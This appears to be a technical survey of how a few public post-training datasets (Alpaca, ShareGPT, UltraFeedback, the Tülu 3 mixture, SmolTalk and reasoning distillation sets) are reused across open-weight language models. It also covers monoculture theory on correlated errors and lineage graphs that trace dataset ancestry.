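# Shared Post-Training Datasets in Open-Weight Language Models and Their Effect on Model Diversity

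## How a few public datasets became the common stock of open post-training

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters anyone can download and run. Developers have released thousands of open-weight chat models, many of them tuned on the same few public datasets (Alpaca, ShareGPT, UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 mixture and some others) or on newer datasets built from them. Dataset monoculture means that many models are tuned on data from the same few datasets. It matters mainly because people use one model to check another and switch models when one disappoints them. In both cases, they assume that the models fail on different questions and answer in different ways.

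Shared tuning data is only one reason two models might agree. They may have started from the same base model or learned from the same web pages. They may also agree more because both have become more accurate, and some ways of measuring agreement exaggerate it. Weighing these explanations requires some knowledge of what the tuning data looks like, who wrote it, and why developers keep reusing it.

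### Training stages and their data

A language model is first pretrained on running text, which is cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). It learns to predict each token from the ones before it. After "by March the ice had begun to," for example, it might predict "crack." *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining a small model of 1.7 billion parameters on about 11 trillion tokens, using roughly $250,000 of computing. The resulting model, called a base model, may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often list questions together.

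Everything after pretraining is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same prediction task but uses examples that pair a prompt with the response the model should imitate. For instance, the prompt "Explain in one sentence why ice floats" comes with the response "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it." Developers usually compute the training error on the response alone, so the model isn't trained to produce the prompts.

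A preference dataset holds two or more responses to each prompt and a mark for the better one. Suppose the prompt asks for a note declining a dinner invitation. Response one reads "Thank you for asking me. I can't come on Friday, but I hope you have a lovely evening"; response two reads "Can't make it." Somebody, or some model, marks response one as better. The older way to use such pairs is to train a separate reward model that scores responses, and then to apply reinforcement learning against its scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, give its objective in full; with shorter symbols, DPO maximises the average over all pairs of

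$$\log \sigma\Big(\beta \, \Big[\log \frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)} - \log \frac{p(r)}{p_0(r)}\Big]\Big)$$

$c$ is the chosen response to a prompt and $r$ is the rejected one. $p$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and $p_0$ is the probability that a frozen copy from the start of training assigns to it. The developer chooses the constant $\beta$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the number inside $\sigma$ is zero and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. Training pushes the output of $\sigma$ towards 1. If training doubles the probability of the polite note and halves that of the curt one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the number inside $\sigma$ becomes about 0.14 and the output rises to about 0.53.

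DPO needs only a file of preference pairs and takes little compute. In a comparison by Lambert and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one and reached a similar average score. This helps explain why developers so easily reuse each other's preference files.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Lambert and colleagues introduced, trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. For example, a dataset might pair the question "A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?" with the answer 54, without a worked response. The model writes its own attempts, and a program extracts the final number from each. A correct attempt receives a fixed reward (10 points in Tülu 3), and a wrong one receives nothing. Training also subtracts a penalty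 from the reward if the model drifts too far from the starting model.

Finally, distillation means training a student model on text that a teacher model wrote. For example, a developer might send the baker problem to DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, save its working and final answer of 54, and use the problem and response for SFT. The file has the same format as any other SFT file and differs only in the source of the response.

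These types of data constrain a model to different degrees. A shared SFT dataset fixes the wording of the answers a model trains on. A shared preference dataset ranks alternative wordings. A shared RLVR dataset fixes only the question and the correct result, so two models trained on it still learn from answers they write themselves. This suggests that SFT data, especially distilled SFT data, is the most likely source of shared habits, but that is a guess based on how the training works and needs experiments to support it.

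### How the stock built up

Writing tens of thousands of good prompts and answers by hand is slow, so at the end of 2022 *Self-Instruct* used a language model to generate them. It started from 175 instruction–answer pairs written by people and prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 with samples of these to produce more. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison et al., 2023) counts 82,439 examples in the resulting set. A few months later, Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) simplified the procedure. It used the same 175 pairs and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions and their answers for less than $500, and the Stanford group then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA base model on the result.

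ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users posted on a website of that name, so real people wrote the prompts and OpenAI's models wrote most of the responses. A team of academics trained a chat model, Vicuna, on these conversations in spring 2023 but never released its exact dataset, and later developers mostly used a copy compiled by someone else. The version that Wang and colleagues used has 168,864 examples, after they split long conversations into blocks. OpenAssistant, from the same spring, differs from the other early datasets in that volunteers wrote both the prompts and the responses. Wang and colleagues count 34,795 examples in it.

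Wang and colleagues trained one base model, LLaMA 13B, on each of twelve datasets available by then. No single dataset was best at everything. ShareGPT gave the highest average score of any one dataset, 42.0, but a mixture of seven existing datasets reached 45.2. The researchers called the models trained on this mixture Tülu. Nearly every later collection is a similar mixture.

Preference data became common stock slightly later, in the autumn of 2023. UltraFeedback takes some 64,000 prompts from older datasets, including UltraChat, Evol-Instruct and FLAN v2. A varied pool of open and proprietary models wrote four responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 rated them. UltraChat itself contains about 1.5 million dialogues in which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns. Lewis Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models and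 datasets, used both datasets to train a model called Zephyr. They started with the base model Mistral 7B and applied SFT on about 200,000 filtered UltraChat dialogues, then DPO on UltraFeedback. The recipe needed only two public datasets and no human annotators, and was easy to copy.

OpenHermes 2.5, which the pseudonymous developer Teknium released at about the same time, combines earlier synthetic datasets into a set of about a million examples, with most of the responses generated by GPT-4. In 2024, the Magpie method removed the need for seed prompts. An instruction-tuned model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn. Because the model predicts text, it continues with a plausible user request, which it answers in a second step. The Magpie researchers ran this on Llama 3 Instruct models and kept 300,000 of the best results, each with a prompt and response generated by the same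 model.

Two large mixtures followed at the end of 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published Tülu 3, with 939,344 SFT prompts, and Hugging Face published SmolTalk, with 1.1 million pairs. Ben Allal and colleagues built SmolTalk because their base model, when tuned on existing public sets such as OpenHermes 2.5, performed worse than rival small models tuned by their own makers. Its largest part is 431,000 conversations that Llama 3.1 405B generated with the Magpie method. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated new examples of rewriting, summarising and following detailed constraints. Roughly 43% of SmolTalk is older material, including 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5 and 50,000 from MetaMathQA, a mathematics set. OpenHermes 2.5 already contains MetaMathQA, so the same example can appear in SmolTalk twice under different source names.

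The newest shared datasets are for reasoning. NuminaMath (2024) contains about 860,000 human-written mathematics problems from school exercises, exams and olympiads, with solutions that GPT-4 rewrote step by step. DeepSeek-R1 then became available to everyone as a teacher model, with long, visible chains of reasoning and a licence that permitted distillation. The first OpenThoughts set has 114,000 examples, mostly existing questions with R1's responses. Its successor, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million, with Alibaba's QwQ-32B as the teacher. Hugging Face's Mixture-of-Thoughts collects 350,000 R1 responses. The largest of these releases, NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron dataset, has more than 40 million samples according to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026). A related NVIDIA set pairs real users' chat prompts and competitive programming problems with answers from R1 and critiques by QwQ-32B.

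### The Tülu 3 mixture, one step back

Lambert and colleagues publish the counts for their SFT mixture, and the origin of each part is documented. The table groups the nineteen parts by who wrote the text, which makes the mixture easier to judge.

| Part of the Tülu 3 SFT mixture | Examples | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five "persona" sets for mathematics, Python and exact instructions | 284,919 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Python |
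| CoCoNot, WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix (safety and refusals) | 110,983 | Mostly models, some users and annotators | Models of the GPT family |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | 107,276 | A model, rewriting Code Alpaca prompts | GPT-4 |
| WildChat | 100,000 | Real users | GPT-4 |
| Aya | 100,000 | Volunteers in many languages | The same volunteers |
| FLAN v2 | 89,982 | Researchers, on top of older language tasks | Labels of the older tasks |
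| NuminaMath-TIR | 64,312 | Competition and exam setters | GPT-4 |
| OpenMathInstruct 2 | 50,000 | People, plus model-written variants | Llama 3.1 405B |
| No Robots, OpenAssistant | 16,632 | Paid experts; volunteers | The same people |
| SciRIFF, TableGPT | 15,000 | Researchers, from papers and tables | Answers from the source data |
| Hand-written answers about the model itself | 240 | The Tülu team | The Tülu team |

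The prompts are varied, but summing the rows shows that OpenAI's models wrote roughly two thirds of the responses. People or older human-labelled data account for a little under a quarter, and Llama and Claude for the rest. Some of that concentration arose because Lambert and colleagues kept a response if a person or a frontier model had written it, and otherwise had GPT-4o write a new one. This is a sensible rule that raises quality, but it also reduces the variety of authors.

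Some parts of the mixture trace back to older data through more than one step. The second-largest single set derives from Code Alpaca, which consists of 20,022 examples that text-davinci-003 wrote in the style of Alpaca. OpenMathInstruct 2 was built from the training questions of two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The RLVR stage uses the same questions again, 7,473 from GSM8K and 7,500 from MATH.

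The full recipe is to collect and clean the prompts, then apply SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. For the DPO step, the team adapted the UltraFeedback procedure. Four models from a pool answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating becomes the chosen one, and a random answer with a lower mean becomes the rejected one. The team also mixed in answers from its own SFT model, which improved the results. It trained the final 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 such pairs, using a variant of the formula above that divides each term by the length of the response to keep the model from gaining an advantage by writing longer answers.

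When the team retrained the 8-billion-parameter SFT model without the persona sets, its score on IFEval, a test of exact instructions such as "answer in three paragraphs", fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Without the mathematics data, the GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1, while most other scores barely moved. These scores measure skills and don't directly show whether two models make the same mistakes. But they do show that a subset of SFT data can greatly change one particular behaviour, which any argument about inherited faults requires at minimum.

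### Why developers keep using the same sets

The plainest reason developers reuse public datasets is that it saves them the cost of making their own. Paid experts produced the 9,500 examples in No Robots. A model generated five times as many for Alpaca for under $500, but synthetic data costs more when developers want a good teacher model and millions of examples. Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025) say in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* that distilling their own data would typically have meant running teachers 10 to 20 times the size of their 1.5-billion-parameter model. They relied mainly on existing datasets instead.

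Licences narrow the choice further. Lambert and colleagues checked the terms of each candidate dataset by hand, including any datasets it contained. They dropped ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to have their conversations used for training, removed the ShareGPT portion of UltraFeedback, and passed over another preference set, HelpSteer2, for the same reason. Even so, some subsets of the Tülu 3 mixture carry non-commercial terms, according to the asset list in *PreFT* (2026). The SFT mixture for the Swiss model in *Apertus* (2025) was also filtered by licence. Teams that screen this way tend to end up with overlapping shortlists, even if they don't intend to.

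Teams also choose datasets that earlier papers found effective. Ben Allal and colleagues tested several mathematics sets and found that NuminaMath helped most on the MATH benchmark and MetaMathQA on GSM8K. Podolskiy and colleagues chose the same two, citing that finding and their own experiments. They also reused several other components of SmolTalk, included 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, as SmolTalk does, and started from the Tülu 3 preference mixture for DPO. For preference data, Ben Allal and colleagues compared UltraFeedback with three alternatives and found it the most consistently effective, as earlier studies had.

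Researchers also reuse datasets because a new method is hard to judge if the data changes along with it, so good experimental practice adds to the monoculture. Lambert and colleagues first trained the newer Llama 3.1 on their old Tülu 2 mixture as a baseline. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every family of experimental models gets the same 200,000 conversations from three NVIDIA datasets, so that differences between the families come from the earlier stage under study.

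Lambert and colleagues note that, as of November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by user votes, had released its post-training data. So a developer who wants data with a track record has to choose among the public sets.

### Recent models

Developers were still reusing public datasets in the autumn of 2026. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, gives the most complete account. It documents a model with 106 billion parameters whose SFT prompts and responses, 9.01 million examples in total, all came from 17 public datasets. The team commissioned no human annotation and regenerated no responses. After SFT alone, the model scored 90.8 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, against 84.2 for the version tuned by the base model's developer, but it trailed by 68.2 to 73.9 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Public data is clearly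 good enough to build on, which is the best argument for reusing it.

The provenance table in that report shows older datasets reappearing under new names. NuminaMath comes in through two separate collections, one of which also includes OpenThoughts3 and Mixture-of-Thoughts. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS generated responses for several of the 17. One tool-use dataset derives from ShareGPT conversations, which the Tülu team had rejected on legal grounds two years earlier. A developer who reads only the permissive Apache licence on its front page would not notice this origin.

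Small projects draw on the same shelf. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a training mix of 5,976 purpose-made examples and 15,001 public ones from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Agentic-v1, a Hermes function-calling set and a tool-use set called ToolACE. ToolACE is also an ancestor of one of Amazon's 17. So a set of small research agents and a 106-billion-parameter model have an ingredient in common, which neither project had any reason to plan. (The clean version of the small-agent mix leaves out 1,751 of the public examples because they contained stock refusals.)

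Among these examples, Amazon's model, the small agents and the inoculation experiments all used NVIDIA datasets. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company released a third generation of post-training data for both SFT and reinforcement learning. In 2023, by contrast, most suppliers of such data were universities, volunteers and hobbyists. A few well-documented cases cannot establish how common this reuse is, because developers who disclose their training data may also be the most inclined to use public datasets. Counting reuse requires dataset ancestries and model hub records.

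### Shared prompts, shared teachers, shared recipes

Two models described as "trained on the same data" may share only the prompts. Lambert and colleagues kept the prompts of UltraFeedback but replaced its responses and ratings with new ones produced by newer models. A model tuned on the original dataset and a model tuned on the new one therefore learn from different answers to the same prompts. Similarly, NuminaMath's problems circulate with solutions by GPT-4 in some datasets and by R1 in others.

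Or the models may share a teacher. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the responses in two of Amazon's 17 datasets, one of general reasoning problems and one of research tasks with web search. The questions have little in common, but a model trained on either dataset could pick up the teacher's turns of phrase and errors.

Teams can also share a training recipe without sharing any data. Podolskiy and colleagues used the length-normalised form of DPO with the same strength setting ($\beta = 5$), learning rate and number of passes as the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, and their preference data was largely the same too. But another team could run the Tülu procedure on fresh prompts, have GPT-4o rate the answers on the same four scales, and still end up with a model that leans towards the kind of answers GPT-4o rates highly.

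Prompts, teacher-written responses and training scripts usually arrive together, since a finished dataset contains the first two in one file and often comes with the script. That makes it hard to tell which of the three is responsible for what two finished models have in common. The base model also affects the result. When Lambert and colleagues applied the same SFT mixture to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the models scored 31.5 and 49.4 on MATH, so sharing a dataset does not make different base models perform the same.

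### Diversity within a model and across models

Within-model diversity is often confused with across-model diversity. The first is how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary, and the second is how much the answers or errors of different models differ from one another. A model that gives much the same answer each time has low within-model diversity, whether or not other models give that answer too.

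Four imaginary models are each asked many times to name a fruit. Model A always answers "apple" and model B always answers "mango", while models C and D each pick at random from the same list of ten fruits. Two answers from A always match, but an answer from A never matches one from B. Two answers from C match one time in ten, and so do an answer from C and an answer from D. A and B therefore differ completely from each other, even though neither ever varies its answer. C and D both give varied answers, but no number of questions about fruit would tell them apart.

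The choice of measure matters. If a researcher pools each pair's answers and counts the different fruits, the count is two for A and B and ten for C and D. C and D therefore look like the more diverse pair, although a user who switches from C to D gains nothing. Now suppose the developers of A and B both tune their models on a public dataset in which the fruit is always an apple. B changes its answer, and the two models become identical on this question. Neither is more repetitive than before, so a study that looked only at repetition within each model would find no change.

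## Theory: why shared training data could produce shared failures

The theory of algorithmic monoculture began with the question of what happens when firms that used to judge job applicants separately start to rely on one algorithm. Much of the reasoning also applies to chat models that learn from one dataset, though some of it depends on features of a job market that chat models lack.

### Two firms, one ranking

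*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The two evaluators make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

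A numerical case needs a rule for how rankings go wrong. One that Kleinberg and Raghavan use is the Mallows model, in which a ranking has probability

$$\Pr(\text{ranking}) = \frac{\varphi^{-d}}{Z}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and $\varphi > 1$ measures accuracy. With $\varphi = 2$, each additional misordered pair halves the probability.

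Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm, the evaluators have $\varphi = 2$, and the algorithm has $\varphi = 2.2$. The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 62.07 | 61.35 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.08 | 61.94 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both switch, and each ends up with 61.94, slightly less than the 62.07 it had when both used people.

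Sharing the algorithm hurts whichever firm hires second. The first firm's average rises from 71.43 to 73.88 with the algorithm, while the second firm's falls from 52.72 to 50.00. When the second firm uses its own evaluator, it reassesses the remaining candidates and may find a strong one its rival overlooked. It can only take the runner-up if it uses the shared list, and both firms miss the best candidate if the list ranks her last.

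A loss of 0.2% is small, and the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are modest too. With three firms and four candidates, the average falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. In a case with a different kind of noise, the total falls by about 4%. They prove that under the Mallows model, however accurate the evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm causes a loss of this kind. A much more accurate algorithm avoids the loss, and in the example above, a perfect one would raise the average to 75. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard model of noisy rankings, sharing has no effect.

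*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) gives an upper bound on the value lost when firms each choose selfishly. The firms still get at least half the total value of the best combination of choices, provided that no candidate has negative value and every source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without the condition on advice, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

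The hiring result does not apply directly to people who consult chat models, because they don't compete for a limited supply of good answers. But they can still benefit from an independent second opinion. Someone who checks a doubtful answer with another model hopes to catch what the first one missed, and that is less likely if both models learned from the same examples.

### The component-sharing hypothesis

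Developers of chat models seldom share a whole system, but they often share parts. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the argument to this case. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same components, such as training data or a foundation model (a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks), will more often all fail the same people. To test it, they defined a measure of homogenization. For $k$ models with failure rates $f_1, \dots, f_k$,

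$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ models fail the same person})}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_k}$$

The denominator is how often all the models would fail together if their failures were independent. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes were independent, both lenders would refuse 1% of those applicants. If both actually refuse 3%, then $H = 3$.

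A value of $H$ above 1 does not by itself show a shared component. Suppose half of all cases are trivial and each lender independently errs on 20% of the rest. Each then errs on 10% of all cases and both err on 2%, so $H$ is 2 only because some cases are hard for everyone. The maximum $H$ also depends on accuracy. Two identical models have $H = 10$ if they err 10% of the time, but only $H = 2$ if they err half the time. The informative test therefore compares setups that differ in sharing and in little else.

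Bommasani and colleagues ran such a comparison on datasets used to study algorithmic fairness, including one of 1,000 German credit contracts and another of US census records for 3.6 million people. They trained three models on the census data, one to predict whether a person had a job, one to predict how their income compared with the poverty line, and one to predict whether they had health insurance. The three models learned from the same records in the "fixed" condition and from separate, equally large sets of records from the same source in the "disjoint" condition. The researchers repeated this with logistic regression, support vector machines, boosted trees and small neural networks, and averaged 25 runs for each setting.

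Sharing records generally raised $H$ but left error rates nearly identical, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference. In some settings, however, models trained on disjoint records were just as homogeneous or more so. The gap also shrank as the training sets grew, because two large samples from one source contain much the same information. If post-training works similarly, models trained on different examples from one large GPT-4-written collection may end up about as alike as models trained on the same file.

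Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. The image models predicted from photographs of celebrities whether a person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some were trained on these photographs alone. Others started from CLIP, a model pretrained on a far larger set of images and captions. These were either fully retrained (fine-tuning) or left unchanged, with a simple classifier trained on CLIP's output (probing). The models without CLIP were the most homogeneous, followed by the probed and then the fine-tuned models, although the hypothesis predicted that the models without CLIP would be the least homogeneous. The text models all started from RoBERTa, an earlier language model, and probing gave the highest $H$. A method that changes only 0.08% of RoBERTa's parameters gave about the same $H$ as full fine-tuning, so the fraction of parameters that models share is a poor guide to how often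 they fail together.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the image result arose because the models without CLIP picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's broader training protected the others. If this conjecture also holds for chat models, a narrow shared dataset could make them alike, and a broadly trained base model could dampen the effect.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

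The cost of shared errors is easiest to calculate for a panel of judges, such as several language models that grade the same answers. Suppose $N$ judges err equally often and the correlation between any two judges' errors is $r$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If the errors of one judge have variance $v$, the average over the panel has variance

$$\frac{v}{N}\big(1 + (N-1)\,r\big)$$

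An average over $n$ independent judges would have variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

For ten judges with $r = 0.68$, the denominator is $1 + 9 \times 0.68 = 7.12$, so the panel is worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is about 1.5 here (Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*).

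The same correlation $r$ determines how much a user gains by switching models. If two models each err with probability $p$, both err with probability $p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.2$, that is 4% when errors are independent and about 15% when $r = 0.68$. So when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 74% of the time, compared with 20% if errors were independent.

The formula holds for raw error rates only if the judges' errors have equal variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) specifies, and Kohli adds that it assumes roughly equal correlations between all pairs. It also does not predict how often a majority vote is right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three frontier models with an average error correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges under the formula. Their majority vote was right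 on 93.3% of items, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven judges equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. The frontier judges were individually more accurate, and here that outweighed their lack of independence.

### When sharing helps

Accuracy can justify a shared component too. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 4%. Their developers then adopt a common dataset that halves the error rate but makes the remaining errors identical. Someone who uses one model now gets 10% wrong answers instead of 20%, but someone who consults both is worse off, because both models now fail on 10% of questions instead of 4%. If the dataset cut each model's error rate below 4%, both users would gain. Similarly, a good public set of examples for refusing dangerous requests may be worth sharing if most developers would do much worse alone.

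*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) presents the best-known result in favour of monoculture in the hiring literature. Peng and Garg model a large market in which firms agree on what makes a good applicant, applicants have their own preferences among firms, and there are fewer jobs than applicants. When all firms use the same noisy score, every applicant above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and picks a favourite. When each firm has its own score, a single lucky score is enough to get a job, so the cutoff rises and many people must settle for a firm they like less. On average, applicants do better under monoculture, and the same number are left without a job either way.

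Firms hire worse applicants when they share a score than when each uses its own. With many firms and noise that rarely takes extreme values, separate scores lead the market to hire almost exactly the best applicants, even if each score is poor. With a shared score, the same mistakes remain however many firms there are. Sharing a score also makes some strong applicants more likely to end up without a job.

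Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture does not shut more people out of work, because the number of jobs is fixed. They grant that more people would find work under separate algorithms if firms hired everyone above a set score, but reply that this amounts to assuming more jobs. Chat models, however, are much closer to the set-score case, because one model's correct answer does not prevent another model from answering correctly. Shared errors can therefore leave more questions that no model answers correctly.

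Peng and Garg find that when all firms use the same score, applicants gain nothing by applying to more of them. They count this in monoculture's favour, because better-off applicants can afford more applications. For someone who asks five chat models the same question, the same effect is a drawback, because each extra answer may only repeat the first.

Two of Hedden and Raghavan's other points do apply to datasets. They argue that faults are easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm, and one popular dataset is likewise easier to inspect than fifty obscure ones. This helps only if someone inspects and corrects the dataset and developers then retrain their models. They also accept that separate algorithms pool more information than a single one of similar quality, though a shared system that combined several algorithms could have the same advantage.

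### Whether retraining can restore independence

Developers who have to share a dataset might still hope to train models that fail on different questions. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how often $k$ individually accurate yes-or-no classifiers, trained on the same dataset, all get the same case wrong. This depends on whether the errors come from the data or from random choices during training, such as the order of the examples.

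Errors that come from random choices are fixable. Let $q$ be the probability that a single training run gets a particular case wrong. Let $\rho$ be an upper limit on how often two fresh datasets from the same source would lead to different answers on that case if the random choices stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues prove that when $q$ is below one half, $k$ runs on one dataset all fail on the case with probability at most

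$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k$$

for at least a fraction $1 - \sqrt{\rho}$ of possible datasets. With $q = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.01$ and five runs, the bound is about 0.2%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. It may seem odd that stability across datasets should produce variety across models. But if the choice of dataset hardly affects the answer, the remaining errors come mostly from the random choices, and each run makes those afresh. Training methods with this stability need a great deal of data, and Cohen and colleagues say that giving each model its own portion of a larger dataset is usually cheaper.

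Models trained on the same dataset can share errors caused by missing data. Suppose one example in 10,000 concerns a rare dialect, and a classifier must see at least one such example to learn to handle the dialect. A dataset of 10,000 random examples has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case every model trained on it may fail on the dialect. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 46,000 examples. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, reducing the probability of joint failure to $\gamma$ requires a dataset larger by a factor that grows with $\log(1/\gamma)$. Training more models on the same data does not remove this requirement.

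The proof assumes that every label is correct. Cohen and colleagues note that it would need to be extended to cover noisy labels, since shared noise can itself cause shared failures. The theorem therefore does not cover wrong answers from a teacher model, and collecting more answers from the same teacher might only repeat the errors.

An appendix also considers a shared pretrained model. Suppose that, after tuning, half of all base models get a question wrong 40% of the time and the other half never do. If two developers pick base models independently, their tuned models both fail on the question 4% of the time. If they share one randomly chosen base model, both fail 8% of the time, although each developer's error rate is 20% either way. The same argument applies to sharing a tuning set, or to sharing both. Shared base models and shared tuning sets create dependence in the same mathematical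 way, so only measurement can show which matters more.

### From classifiers to chat models

This gives reason to expect that sharing post-training data makes models' failures more alike, but it does not establish by how much. The models Bommasani and colleagues tested sorted people, pictures or short texts into categories and did not write replies.

The census classifiers learned only from their records, but a base model has learned from trillions of tokens before post-training begins, so a chat model may still have learned about a topic that its tuning data omits. Two base models trained on the same web pages may also share a gap that no tuning dataset caused.

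Real overlap is also usually partial. The experiments compared complete sharing of records with none, whereas only about 9% of SmolTalk, for instance, comes from OpenHermes 2.5. The theory does not predict how strongly errors would correlate at that level of overlap, or how much the correlation would depend on the subject of the shared examples. Both $H$ and $r$ also require answers that are right or wrong, so they cannot capture the similarity between two models that write nearly the same poem.

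Even for right-or-wrong questions, the measured excess agreement depends on the null model, which is the assumption about how independent models would behave. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove that any pattern of right and wrong answers is compatible with independence if the null model includes enough hidden factors. A null model should account for hard questions, but one flexible enough to fit every pattern would also hide real dependence. Experiments that change only the training data are less exposed to this problem because they can compare agreement on the same questions with and without shared data.

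## What dataset ancestry shows about reuse

How similar shared data could make two models depends partly on how much they share, which is hard to tell from dataset names. SmolTalk, for example, contains data that traces back through OpenHermes 2.5 and MetaMathQA to questions from GSM8K and MATH. A dataset lineage records these links as a directed graph, in which each dataset is a point and an arrow, or edge, runs from each source to the dataset built from it. Researchers can use a graph of a few hundred datasets to check whether most of them trace back to the same few.

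### Building a lineage graph

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory have drawn two large graphs of dataset ancestry. *OpenDataArena* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents the first alongside a leaderboard of post-training datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026), published four months later, presents the second. The papers share several authors and use nearly the same method, so the second graph is an update of the first, not an independent check on it.

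The work starts from a list of well-known datasets, called seeds. Language models acting as agents then read each seed's documentation. In the version by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.1 extracts links to papers, code repositories and blog posts from the seed's Hugging Face page, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fetches and summarizes them. GPT-5.1 then lists the datasets that went into the seed, with instructions to skip any that the documentation mentions only as a benchmark or for comparison.

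Each item on the list becomes a record containing the source, how the new dataset uses it, a confidence score and the evidence for the link. A developer may have copied the source whole or in part, kept its questions and had a stronger model answer them, rewritten the questions, used them as seeds for new ones, or merged several sources. If a dataset is documented only as "based on" another, the agent guesses the type of use from the context or records a direct copy.

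Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, merges repeated records and matches informal names to exact Hugging Face identifiers. The system deletes any edge whose source is newer than the dataset supposedly built from it, and human experts review edges with low confidence scores. The system then repeats the procedure for every source until it reaches datasets that have no documented sources, called roots, or that appeared before 2020. Neither paper reports how often the finished edges are wrong.

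### Size and depth

The *OpenDataArena* graph grew from 70 seeds to 411 datasets and 941 edges. The later graph grew from 83 seeds to 430 datasets and 971 edges. Both have about 2.3 edges per dataset.

Depth is the number of generations behind a dataset. One chain in the later graph runs from Open-Platypus to OpenHermes 2.5, WebInstructSub, DeepMath-103K, OmniThought and OmniThought-0528. The last of these, a mathematics and reasoning dataset from 2025, has five documented generations behind it on this path alone.

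The two papers report very different average depths. The last column below is a recalculation that excludes the roots, assuming Li and colleagues counted them as depth 0.

| Domain | Average depth, *OpenDataArena* | Average depth, Li and colleagues | Share of roots, Li and colleagues | Li and colleagues' average without roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.18 | 2.92 | 38% | 4.7 |
| Code | 4.15 | 2.12 | 44% | 3.8 |
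| General | 4.83 | 1.05 | 68% | 3.3 |
| Science | 3.71 | 2.82 | 48% | 5.4 |

Neither paper defines average depth, but much of the gap between their figures is probably due to roots, which are datasets not derived from any other. Li and colleagues' figures cover every dataset in a domain, including many roots, while Cai and colleagues started from top-ranked datasets, which tend to come late in a long chain. Without the roots, the two papers' figures for mathematics and code are close.

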